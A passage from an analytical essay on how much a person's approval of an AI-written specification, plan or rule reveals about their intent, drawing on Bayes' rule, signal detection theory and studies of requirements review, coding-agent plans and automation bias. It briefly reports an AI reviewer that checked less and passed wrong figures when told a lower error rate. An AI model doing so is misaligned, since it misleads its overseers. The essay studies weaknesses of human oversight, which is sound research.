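Now everything in the result must be in both lists, and everything in both lists must be in the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the two versions differ like this:

| Result | Does the one-way version allow it? | Does the two-way version allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
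| 2 | Yes | No |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 2, 5 | No | No |

None of the intent was tacit, since any of the reviewers could have said that an empty list is the wrong answer here. They may have missed the fault because people often read "if" as "if and only if". Someone who hears "if it rains, the match is off" will usually assume that the match is on if it stays dry.

The method that did find the fault takes an example with a known right answer, swaps in a wrong answer, and checks whether the specification rejects it. A good specification accepts only the right answers, and all of them, but this one accepted some wrong ones. Lahiri reports that, over the whole evaluation, automated checks of this kind found three specifications with the wrong label and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent, all of which the human labellers had missed.

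Five errors do not establish an error rate, and Lahiri chose this example to make a point about automated checking. The reviewers were grading someone else's specifications and had no system at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a principal would. But they knew how to read formal specifications, which most principals do not. The example shows that a person can fully understand the intent, read the text as an expert, and still approve a specification that allows an absurd result.

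### Wrong clauses and missing clauses

The two clauses in GPT-4's specification correctly required that the result contain only common elements and not repeat them. The specification failed because it was incomplete.

Readers can find a wrong clause by comparing its words with what they know, but to find a missing clause they have to remember what ought to be there and notice that it isn't. Suppose GPT-4 had added a third sentence, "The result may leave out some of the common elements." The specification would have allowed exactly the same results as before, yet it is hard to believe that an expert would have called it strong.

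The fault in the clinic's rule is harder to classify. It could be a wrong clause, because the rule specifies a text and some patients need a call, or a missing exception for the confidential clinic. The manager's chances of catching the fault depend less on how it is classified than on whether any of the rule's words bring those patients to mind.

Readers notice some omissions. Most people would spot a missing oven temperature in a recipe because they expect to find one. Similarly, anyone would notice a blank condition or action in Kiro's WHEN … SHALL pattern. But the pattern has no place for exceptions, so a rule without any looks complete.

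A practised reader can bring such expectations to a text. When Meno defines virtue as the ability to rule, Socrates asks whether they should add "justly". The definition doesn't mention justice, but Socrates regularly asks about it.

### Sensing that a text is wrong

Socrates could say what was missing, but many experts would claim that they often sense a text is wrong before they can say why. An experienced lawyer may feel uneasy about a contract on a first reading and need an hour to find the reason. Their claim is the best reply to the distinction between cases and rules, because it treats the text itself as the case. If Polanyi's doctor can recognise a disease without listing its signs, perhaps a principal can recognise a bad specification without thinking of any patient.

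This reply is plausible for some people, and Polanyi's account of how such skills develop suggests which ones. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and taxonomists need years of practice. He says people can learn this kind of diagnosis only by practising under a teacher's guidance. A lawyer who has read thousands of contracts, and seen which ones ended in court, has had something like that training. The clinic manager has had similar training with patients but probably not with written rules, so there is little reason to expect the manager to sense a problem in a rule about patients as readily as in a patient.

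To show that the reply holds for specifications, a researcher would first have to find out what each principal wants without showing them any text, for instance by watching them work or having them decide particular cases. The researcher could then write two equally long and fluent versions of a specification, one that matches those findings and one with a single fault. The fault would be a wrong clause in some pairs and an omission in others. Each principal would read one version, approve or reject it, and say how uneasy it made them before anyone asked for reasons. This order matters if Polanyi is right that attention to the parts can spoil a skill, as when a pianist thinks about their fingers and can no longer play.

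The reply would gain real support if principals felt more uneasy about the faulty versions than about the sound ones, even when they could not name the fault. This would need to be true for omissions as well as for wrong clauses. It would also help to show the same texts to equally experienced people from other workplaces. If they felt just as uneasy, both groups would probably be reacting to poor drafting, and their unease would be weak evidence of what a particular principal wants. The researcher would also have to check whether the uneasy principals rejected the specification, since a busy manager with a vague doubt might well approve it anyway.

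## How much an approval says about intent

Someone who sees only a manager's approval of a rule cannot tell whether the manager checked every word or approved it despite a vague doubt. How strongly the approval indicates the manager's intent depends on two rates.

The *correct-approval rate* is the probability that the principal approves a completion that matches their intent, and the *false-approval rate* is the probability that they approve one that doesn't. The *likelihood ratio* is the correct-approval rate divided by the false-approval rate. If it is 3, the principal is three times as likely to approve a matching completion as a mismatched one. If it is 1, they are equally likely to approve either, so an observer learns nothing from an approval about whether the completion matches the principal's intent.

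The observer also needs a *prior*, the probability that the completion was right before anyone asked the principal. Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words, the probability that an approved completion is right equals the share of all approvals that go to right completions. With *p* for the prior, *a* for the correct-approval rate and *f* for the false-approval rate:

P(match | yes) = *ap* / (*ap* + *f*(1 − *p*))

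The rule is simpler in odds, where the odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after a yes = odds before × *a*/*f*

### The clinic in numbers

Nobody has measured these rates for clinic managers, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reminder rules for 1,000 managers, and 700 of the rules match what the managers want. The managers approve 95% of the matching rules, which is 665, and 30% of the others, which is 90. Of the 755 approved rules, 665 match, so approval raises the probability that a rule matches what its manager wants from 70% to 88%.

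That result depends heavily on the false-approval rate:

| False-approval rate | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability of a match after a yes | Probability of a match after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, managers approve 95% of everything, and the observer knows exactly as much after the answer as before it.

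The top row also shows that a rejection can be much stronger evidence than an approval. The managers reject 35 matching rules and 210 mismatched ones, so only 35 of the 245 rejected rules match. An approval raises the probability that a rule matches by 18 points, while a rejection lowers it by 56. An observer who expects approval three times out of four cannot learn much from getting it. Rejections are rarer, and a mismatched rule is 14 times as likely to be rejected as a matching one.

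The pattern would reverse if managers rejected every faulty rule and half of the sound ones. An approval would then prove a match, and a rejection would leave the probability at 0.54. But people who review plausible drafts on a busy day are probably closer to the managers in the table.

A single false-approval rate also combines very different faults. Suppose 200 of the 300 mismatched rules contain a mistake that anyone at the clinic would spot, such as a reminder that goes out after the appointment, and the managers reject all of them. The other 100 don't account for patients like those of the confidential clinic, and the managers approve 90, which is about the rate for the manager who thought of five patients at random. The overall false-approval rate is still 0.30, and an approved rule is still 88% likely to be right.

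Before the managers read the rules, each rule had a 10% chance (100 in 1,000) of containing one of these silent faults. Among the approved rules, the chance is 12% (90 in 755). An observer should therefore think a silent fault slightly more likely after approval, because the managers removed the obvious mistakes but left nearly all the silent ones.

### Frequent approvals, better models and longer documents

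A high approval rate can occur even when approvals give no information about what users want. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This could mean that users wanted 97% of the commands and rejected the rest. The rate would be the same if they wanted only 70% of the commands but approved 97% of both wanted and unwanted ones. Anthropic suggests that most of the commands were safe and routine, which would explain many of the approvals, but it also says that review can become habitual.

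Better models can also make reviewers look like better judges. If the prior in the clinic example rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and the managers judge as they did in the top row of the table, an approved rule is 98% likely to be right. Someone who only counts how often approved rules turn out well would think the managers had improved, when only the rules they read had. Even managers who approved everything would be right 95% of the time.

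In practice, managers might check less as the AI improves, because they have less reason to. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) mathematically models a worker who weighs the time spent checking AI drafts against the time lost when a defect slips through. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10) of the drafts, or about 0.85%, are defective. As long as the AI errs more often than that, defects slip through in 0.85% of all drafts, whatever its exact error rate.

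The worker's false-approval rate follows if a found defect counts as a rejection. It is 0.85% divided by the AI's error rate:

| AI's error rate | Checking time per draft | False-approval rate | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 2.8% | 35 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 28% | 3.5 |

About 99% of the approved drafts in each row are right. But each approval is only a tenth as informative with the better AI, even though the worker has acted reasonably.

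The exact figures depend on simple assumptions, such as that each draft has at most one serious defect and that the worker knows the AI's error rate. Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

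The problem grows with the length of the specification. Suppose a specification has ten clauses, each with a 0.88 probability of being right after approval. If errors in different clauses are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, still up from about 0.03 before approval. To be 95% sure that the whole document is right, the observer would need managers who approve only about one in every 90 faulty clauses.

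The calculation is pessimistic in treating errors as independent. A model that has misunderstood the request will probably get several clauses wrong at once, so the errors will be concentrated in fewer documents and more documents will be entirely right. But the calculation also assumes that the manager makes ten separate, equally careful decisions, while many tools ask for a single approval of the whole document.

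### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to say yes

People can have a high false-approval rate because they can't tell good rules from bad ones, or because they can tell them apart fairly well but say yes unless something is badly wrong. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's mistakes.

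Imagine that every rule gives its reader some impression of being right. Matching rules give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a bar somewhere on this scale and approves whatever comes above it. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and *response bias* is where the reader puts the bar. Researchers calculate both from the approval rates:

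*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *d*′ is sensitivity, *c* is response bias, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the groups apart. A negative *c* means the reader says yes readily. The managers who approve 95% of the matching rules and 30% of the others have a *d*′ of about 2.2 and a *c* of about −0.6.

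The next table compares three managers who have almost identical sensitivity and differ only in their threshold for approval. The prior is again 0.70.

| Manager | Correct-approval rate | False-approval rate | Match after a yes | Match after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Fairly agreeable | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Very agreeable | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

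The more readily a manager approves specifications, the less an observer can learn about the manager's intent from an approval. A rejection from such a manager is more informative because it is rare.

Politeness is the clearest example of something that can make people more willing to approve without affecting what they can tell apart. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan et al., 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two pieces of technology. They were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. This held even when the two were identical, so the preference there can only be bias. It is less certain that people are this polite to software, but a manager may well want to please the colleague who installed it.

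Fatigue can also make people approve rules more readily. Some survey respondents agree with statements whatever their content, and *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, in which people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and only afterwards reconsider whether to reject it. Reconsidering takes effort, so a respondent who lacks the ability or motivation may skip it. A manager at the end of a long clinic might likewise accept a rule that sounds sensible without reconsidering it.

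But a tired manager may also stop reading. Suppose a manager with rates of 0.95 and 0.30 reads only half the rules and approves the rest unseen. The rates become 0.975 and 0.65, and *d*′ falls from 2.2 to about 1.6, so this manager has also lost sensitivity. In long, monotonous monitoring tasks, people catch fewer targets as time goes on. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that many studies record only how many targets people catch, which cannot show whether they have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them.

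An experiment suggests that AI advice can change how much evidence people require for a judgment without measurably changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, especially when the AI also explained its recommendations. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task did better, but the amount of evidence they required was no steadier.

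This is only loosely similar to approving a draft. Benk and Miller measured how readily people said a theme was present, not how readily they agreed with the AI. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the study doesn't show how professionals would behave in their own field.

A low bar is sometimes the right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for how strong the signs of an error should be before a checker objects. In the terms used here, the checker should object when those signs are more than *β* times as likely in a faulty rule as in a sound one, where

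*β* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed fault)

The costs include what the checker would have gained by answering correctly. If the two costs are equal and the prior is 0.70, *β* is 2.3. If the model is right 97% of the time, *β* rises to 32, so a sensible checker ignores most small doubts. If a missed fault also costs ten times as much as a needless objection, as it might for the confidential patients, *β* falls to about 3.

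People seem to adjust in this direction when faults become rare, at least when they search images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, covering tasks such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that nothing was there, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. In some of the earlier studies it cites, the share of targets that people missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40% only because targets were rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to AI output and argues that checking very accurate output can cost more because the remaining errors are easy to miss.

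If reviewers of specifications behave the same way, improving the model will raise their false-approval rate, but it is far from certain that they do. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and principals rarely get this feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people shifted the other way and began to see the rare category where they previously would not have. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished.

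Not everyone errs towards approval. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own view, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so by Bayes' rule about 73% of the advice people adopted was right.

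These people were reluctant to accept advice, but their acceptance was still weak evidence that the advice was good, because they were poor at telling good advice from bad. They had a view of their own to defend, though, while the clinic manager had no competing rule in mind, which probably makes agreement easier.

### Intent has no answer key

Berger and colleagues could count the wrong yeses because every case had a known answer. For a specification, the user is the only oracle, as Lahiri argues, so no list of right answers exists against which to count mistakes. Records of approvals cannot make up for this. They reveal one number,

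approval rate = *ap* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and leave three unknowns. A company could log a million approvals and know its approval rate to several decimal places, yet have no idea of its false-approval rate.

Intent should not be defined as whatever the user approves. Under that definition, the false-approval rate would always be zero, and the clinic manager would have intended to text the confidential patients. But the manager would withdraw the rule on hearing what it did, and that later decision is also the user's, made with better information. People are the only authority on what they want, but they can still be wrong when asked.

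So the question has an answer, though nobody can observe it directly. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors have no definitive test for sepsis to judge their imperfect tests against. It points out that psychologists have long studied intelligence, fear and trust, which they can measure only indirectly.

Medical statisticians have developed many methods for such cases, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, review 209 articles about them. *Latent class analysis* is the most relevant here. It treats the truth as unobserved and estimates the error rates of several imperfect tests from how often they agree. *Evaluation of Neutrophil Gelatinase-Associated Lipocalin and Cystatin C in Early Diagnosis* sets out the equations for two kidney tests. Adapted to two people who judge the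 same rule, one of them reads:

P(both say yes) = *p* *a*₁ *a*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁ *f*₂

Verdicts from two judges give three independent frequencies but leave five unknowns, so the data alone cannot determine them. With a third judge there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which is usually enough to estimate them all. In principle, a researcher could collect verdicts from the manager, the receptionist and a nurse on several hundred rules, and estimate each person's false-approval rate without knowing which rules were right.

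The equation assumes, however, that one judge's mistakes do not make another's more likely, which is implausible for silent faults. If the manager reads a rule without thinking of the confidential patients, the receptionist may do the same, and the method would count their shared oversight as accuracy. Statisticians have built versions that allow for linked errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different versions can all fit the same data well and still disagree about the error rates.

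Lahiri proposes gathering indirect evidence about a specification, including tests, targeted questions to the user, and comparisons between the code, its documentation and its formal annotations. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting errors, because whoever plants one knows that the clause is wrong. For ordinary drafts, they have to look for other evidence of intent.

The most natural first check on an approval is whether the manager later regrets it. If the manager withdraws the rule after a month, the approval was probably a mistake, unless the manager's wishes have changed. This check misses any fault that never comes to light, such as a text that the mother read and never mentioned. It also covers only approved rules, since a rejected rule never runs. The researcher can therefore estimate what share of the approved rules were wrong, but calculating the false-approval rate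 also requires the number of wrong rules that the managers rejected. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a similar bias in medicine, when only some patients undergo the definitive test.

Another option is to show the manager the same rule again a few weeks later. If the two answers differ and the manager's intent has not changed, exactly one of them was wrong. So if managers change their answer on 20% of the rules, at least 10% of all their answers were mistakes. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that the manager was right, because a manager who forgot the confidential clinic in March will probably forget it again in April.

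The researcher could also hide the rule and have the manager decide how the clinic should contact particular patients. Any decision that differed from the rule would expose a fault, but the cases would have to include a patient affected by it. If 2% of patients attend the confidential clinic, as before, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and reaching 95% would take about 150. Few managers would review that many cases, so the test's success depends heavily on how the researcher chooses them.

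Finally, a researcher can look at what people do. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants wrote rules for placing objects and also demonstrated them. They tended to disagree that their formal specification captured what they intended. The researchers had prepared a set of arrangements based on 12 rules, and each rule appeared in more participants' demonstrations than in their formal specifications or plain-language descriptions.

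The clinic's call records would have revealed the telephone habit in the same way. But people do not always want to keep doing what they do now. A manager who asks for a reminder system wants something at the clinic to change, and the call records cannot show which habits the manager would be glad to end.

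## What people do when shown a model's rewriting

Few researchers have shown people a model's rewriting of their own request and recorded the reaction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), which reports that language models had a negative effect on requirements inspection, notes that earlier research mostly evaluated the models' output. When people took part, they often only judged whether that output was correct, useful or plausible. In several earlier studies the judges were requirements experts, who could assess whether a requirement was well formed but could not tell whether anybody wanted it.

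Mircea and colleagues instead asked the people who had written the requirements. They recruited 26 software students and professionals in Germany, and each wrote five requirements for a new integrated development environment, a program for writing and testing code. Every requirement followed the user-story pattern "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". A moderator put each participant's five requirements into a prompt for the language model GPT-4o, along with the participant's age, gender, education and experience. The prompt told the model to act as a product owner, the person on a software team who represents the users.

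Participants then compared each of the 130 revisions with their own version, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". They rated how well it represented their intent, how readable it was, how clearly it gave its reasons and how well it avoided ambiguity. No participant's median rating fell below "equal" on any of these criteria, most medians were "better", and nobody rated any revision "much worse".

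Participants then answered three yes-or-no questions. In 43% of the evaluations, they said the revision had added something they had not stated but considered important. In 35%, they said it had helped them understand their own requirement. They reported a factual or logical error in only 7 of the 130 revisions.

The 43% figure is the best direct support so far for the idea that people recognise needs they have not stated. On about 56 occasions, someone read a sentence and found a point that mattered to them but that they had just left out of their own version.

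It is harder to infer from this how reliable an approval is. A participant who answered no to the question about additions may have seen no addition, or may have seen one and thought it unimportant, so the 43% is not enough to calculate the share of additions that people accepted.

The rating of intent was also a comparison, and a revision can be closer to what someone wants than their original sentence and still be wrong. The clinic manager might well have rated the texting rule "better" than "remind patients who tend to miss appointments", since it at least specifies when and how to send the reminder.

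The seven reported errors also don't include revisions that missed the participant's intent. A requirement can be factually sound and logical without being what the person wants. When Mircea and colleagues asked what participants had disliked, nine comments mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the theme. One participant said a revision had missed the core of the requirement.

Six of the seven error reports came from the 10 participants the researchers classed as experienced. These participants judged 50 revisions and reported errors in 12% of them, while the other 16 judged 80 and reported one error, or about 1%. The less experienced participants would have reported about ten errors at the experienced group's rate.

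Mircea and colleagues think the experienced participants were better at noticing errors. That seems likely, because they also reported more helpful additions, so they were not just harder to please. If the seven error reports had been spread at random across the 130 revisions, at least six would have come from the experienced group only about 1% of the time. However, one exacting participant could have made several of the six reports, and the model may have made more mistakes when it wrote for experts.

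The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the revisions matched their intent. If the less experienced participants did miss errors, they were still about as satisfied with the result as the more experienced participants.

### Recognition, good prose or politeness

Participants may have rated the revisions highly because they recognised their own needs in them, liked the writing, or wanted to be agreeable. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

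The prompt asked for clarity, and participants mostly praised the writing. Thirteen comments mentioned clearer and more precise wording and another 13 mentioned readability, while only two said that the model had preserved the original idea. People who find a sentence pleasant to read may assume it says what they meant.

But participants drew some distinction between a sentence that reads well and a sentence that is right. When Mircea and colleagues analysed the 130 comparisons individually, the improvement in intent was somewhat smaller than the other three (an effect size of 0.76, against about 0.85), and participants chose "worse" more often for intent than for anything else.

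Politeness is harder to rule out. A moderator guided every session, and participants knew which text was their own and that an AI had written the revisions. Mircea and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have deferred to authority or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and that others may have marked the model down because they distrust AI.

An earlier experiment that they describe, by Hymel and Johnson, is slightly more informative because it compared the model's work with a professional's rather than with a hasty first draft. Participants submitted fifty project ideas, and a human expert and GPT-4 each turned every idea into requirements. The participants rated GPT-4's requirements as closer to what they had in mind than the expert's, and about as complete. Style may still explain GPT-4's higher rating.

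Showing participants different versions of the rewriting would help distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the rating of intent, relative to the participant's original, that each explanation predicts if no other applies.

| What the participant reads | Recognition | Good prose | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prose with nothing added | About the same | Closer | Closer |
| A right addition in clumsy prose | Closer | No closer | Closer |
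| A wrong addition in fluent prose | Further away | Closer | Closer |
| A right addition in fluent prose, which the researchers say they plan to discard | Closer | Closer | About the same |

The wrong addition in fluent prose is the most valuable of these because it would give an estimate of the false-approval rate. To be sure the addition is wrong, the researcher could ask participants about their working habits a few weeks earlier. Suppose a participant says that their code must never leave their own computer, and weeks later writes, "As a developer, I want my work saved automatically so that I do not lose it." The researcher could add "with a copy uploaded to the company's server" and see whether the participant objects.

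Mircea and colleagues could easily have included such a test by planting an addition in one of each participant's five revisions. The result would have been rough, because even if all 26 people had rejected the addition, the true false-approval rate could still have been as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. An addition that contradicts something a person has said aloud is also probably easier to catch than one that conflicts with a habit they have never mentioned.

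### Developers reviewing plans

Coding agents give people much longer texts to approve. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their agents write, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another would read a page at most, and thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment. A third said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

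The practitioners often used the plan more to check whether the agent had understood their request than to check whether its proposal would work. This gives some support to treating approval as evidence of intent. But one practitioner said that some constraints were not in any code or document and existed only "in someone's head". A careful reviewer who doesn't know about such a constraint will not notice that the plan violates it.

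Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool for reviewing an agent's plans. It lists a plan's assumptions with the evidence for each, and highlights unusual decisions along with the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase of the plan ends with criteria for deciding whether the work is done. Developers can attach a comment to any part of the plan, whereas in the usual plan modes they describe the problem in a chat.

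Sixteen developers tried Waypoint on Karakeep, an open-source bookmarking program that none of them knew. Each used Waypoint to review a plan for one new feature, and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to review a plan for another. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and feature, and let participants decide when a plan was ready to accept.

With Waypoint, participants made 15 requests that corrected or added to what the software should do, compared with 7 in the ordinary plan modes. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6. They made fewer requests about how the plan was presented (7, compared with 12), presumably because the format already addressed presentation.

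They also spent more than twice as long on it, averaging 18.0 minutes from the first plan to acceptance with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without, including the agent's time for revisions. That works out at one correction of behaviour every 19 minutes in both conditions. The format may have helped mostly by keeping people at the task, but the causation could run the other way, since making and checking corrections also takes time. An ordinary plan mode with a minimum reading time would be a good comparison.

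Some of these requests went beyond the ticket, the written feature description that participants worked from. One ticket required a way to recover deleted bookmarks and made automatic cleanup optional. A participant asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a countdown of the days remaining. The accepted plan included the countdown, and the agent built it.

Requirements engineers would expect this. The participant reacted to a concrete proposal by adding a requirement that the ticket lacked. It is less clear whether anyone had the 30 days in mind beforehand, since the participants did not own Karakeep and this one may have settled on a sensible number while reading.

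After using Waypoint, participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in participants' comprehension quiz scores or in their ratings of whether they knew what the plan would change, knew why, or could explain it to a colleague.

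The study doesn't show whether Waypoint made people better informed or only more confident. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about Karakeep's code rather than the plan, and with 16 participants the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. People were more willing to approve plans with Waypoint, but that isn't evidence of better judgement, since the increase might have been the same for bad plans.

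The experiment could not test this, because it seems to have contained hardly any bad plans. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans, and every resulting program passed every test of the ticket's requirements. So did 16 programs that agents wrote from the ticket without a plan. The prior was so high that developers who approved every plan unread would have looked like excellent reviewers.

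Seven of the 32 planning sessions contained no request, question or comment from the developer, and those plans were also accepted. Approval without any comment is probably weaker evidence than approval after several corrections, because corrections show that the developer read part of the plan, though not necessarily the rest.

### Approving most plans at Atlassian

A much larger record of approvals comes from Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking program Jira. In 2024 it gave its own engineers an AI system called HULA ("human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents"), which ran on GPT-4. An engineer chose a task in Jira, and HULA proposed which files to change and how. The engineer could edit this plan, ask for another or approve it, and after approval HULA wrote the code. An engineer who was satisfied with the code opened a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review it and merge it into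 the product.

Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, followed 663 tasks through these stages over two months:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asks for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% |
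| Colleagues merge the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans ended in merged code. Most of the other approvals may still have been correct, since a model can write bad code from a good plan, and GPT-4 was a far weaker programmer than current models. Some engineers may also have been trying out a new tool on a task they meant to do themselves.

The 82% is just as hard to interpret. Approving the plan was the only way to see the code, so an engineer who doubted the plan might still have approved it out of curiosity. Engineers could also edit a plan before approving it, so some of the plans they approved were partly their own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted anyone who went no further as having dropped out, so the remaining 18% includes people who lost interest as well as people who disagreed with the plan.

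In a survey, 41% of the 109 engineers who had used HULA as far as the coding stage agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the task themselves. These are percentages of people rather than plans, and some of the other engineers were neutral. Still, they are surprisingly low for a system whose plans engineers approved four times out of five.

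Before the launch, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had also run HULA on 369 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already completed, and checked its plans against the files the engineers had changed. HULA picked exactly the right set of files in 15% of the tasks, versus 84% on a public collection of programming tasks.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including that Atlassian's code is more varied and its task descriptions are much shorter, with a median of 75 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) against 295. Colleagues at Atlassian share a lot of information in meetings and chats, so they have less reason to write it down. HULA therefore did worse where more of the relevant knowledge was unwritten, which is also where an engineer's approval would need to be more reliable.

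The comparison with the approval rate is loose. After the launch, engineers chose which tasks to give HULA and could correct its list of files. There is also more than one way to complete a task, so a plan that differs from what an engineer once did may still be good. But the 15% makes it harder to believe that 82% of HULA's plans were what the engineers would have asked for.

### Useful is not the same as intended

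If users cannot state a need, a model might infer it from how they describe their work. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tested this approach with a system called LENS at the cybersecurity company eSentire. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of twelve interviews with staff, each about an hour long, and a list of the company's software tools. LENS inferred 104 requirements that nobody in the interviews had stated. Two of the company's experts rated each one, and on average they thought 75% would save time.

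That is a good result for a system meant to suggest ideas, which is how Sivakumar and colleagues present it. They say the requirements still need discussion with stakeholders before anyone builds them. But the 75% does not measure how many of the inferred requirements the staff had wanted all along.

The experts' scale ran from "negative time gain", for automation that would take longer than doing the job by hand, to "high time gain". The clinic's texting rule would score high because an automatic text takes less staff time than a telephone call. Telephoning the confidential clinic's patients, as the manager intended, would score near the bottom, so the scale would favor the mistaken rule.

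One of the inferred requirements was to transcribe recorded calls automatically and analyse their quality, because a team leader currently spends two hours a month listening to each analyst's calls. This might well save the 30 to 60 minutes that LENS estimated, but a team leader might want to keep listening, perhaps because that is how they find out that someone is struggling. The time saved is a good reason to propose the change to team leaders, but it doesn't show that they already wanted it.

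Both experts also found many of the suggestions novel, and thought they might not have occurred to the stakeholders. That makes LENS more valuable as a source of ideas. It also makes it less likely that the suggestions were tacit requirements, since a person who has never considered something can hardly have been leaving it unsaid. (They may have had a broader aim that the suggestion serves, such as spending less time on paperwork, but many other suggestions would serve that too.)

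One of the two experts thought 57% of the requirements would save a lot of time, and the other thought 27% would. They agreed moderately on whether a requirement would save any time at all, with a *kappa* of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

LENS also had the simpler task of listing the requirements that interviewees had expressly stated, which the researchers could check against their own list. At its best setting it found all of them, but 27% of what it listed was not on the researchers' list. About two-thirds of the errors they examined came from passages in which someone had only mentioned doing a job by hand. The model tended to treat these remarks as requests to automate the work, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. This is worrying in a system that is also used to infer unstated requirements.

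### Experts who gave up a correct answer

None of these researchers could say how often people approve something that is wrong, because none had an independent record of what each person wanted. In some medical cases the right answer is known, and psychologists have long worried about *automation bias* in such cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can make people follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

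*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured how often experts follow bad advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This percentage matters for treatment because some genetic tests are unreliable when it is too low. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from an AI system, which were very accurate for about half the images and often well off for the rest.

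The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong ended up right after seeing a correct one. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth when they had the AI.

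The 7% may sound reassuringly small, but it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement must be higher. If, say, wrong advice had met a correct first judgement in 190 of the 560 assessments, the rate would be 20%. (The 190 is invented.)

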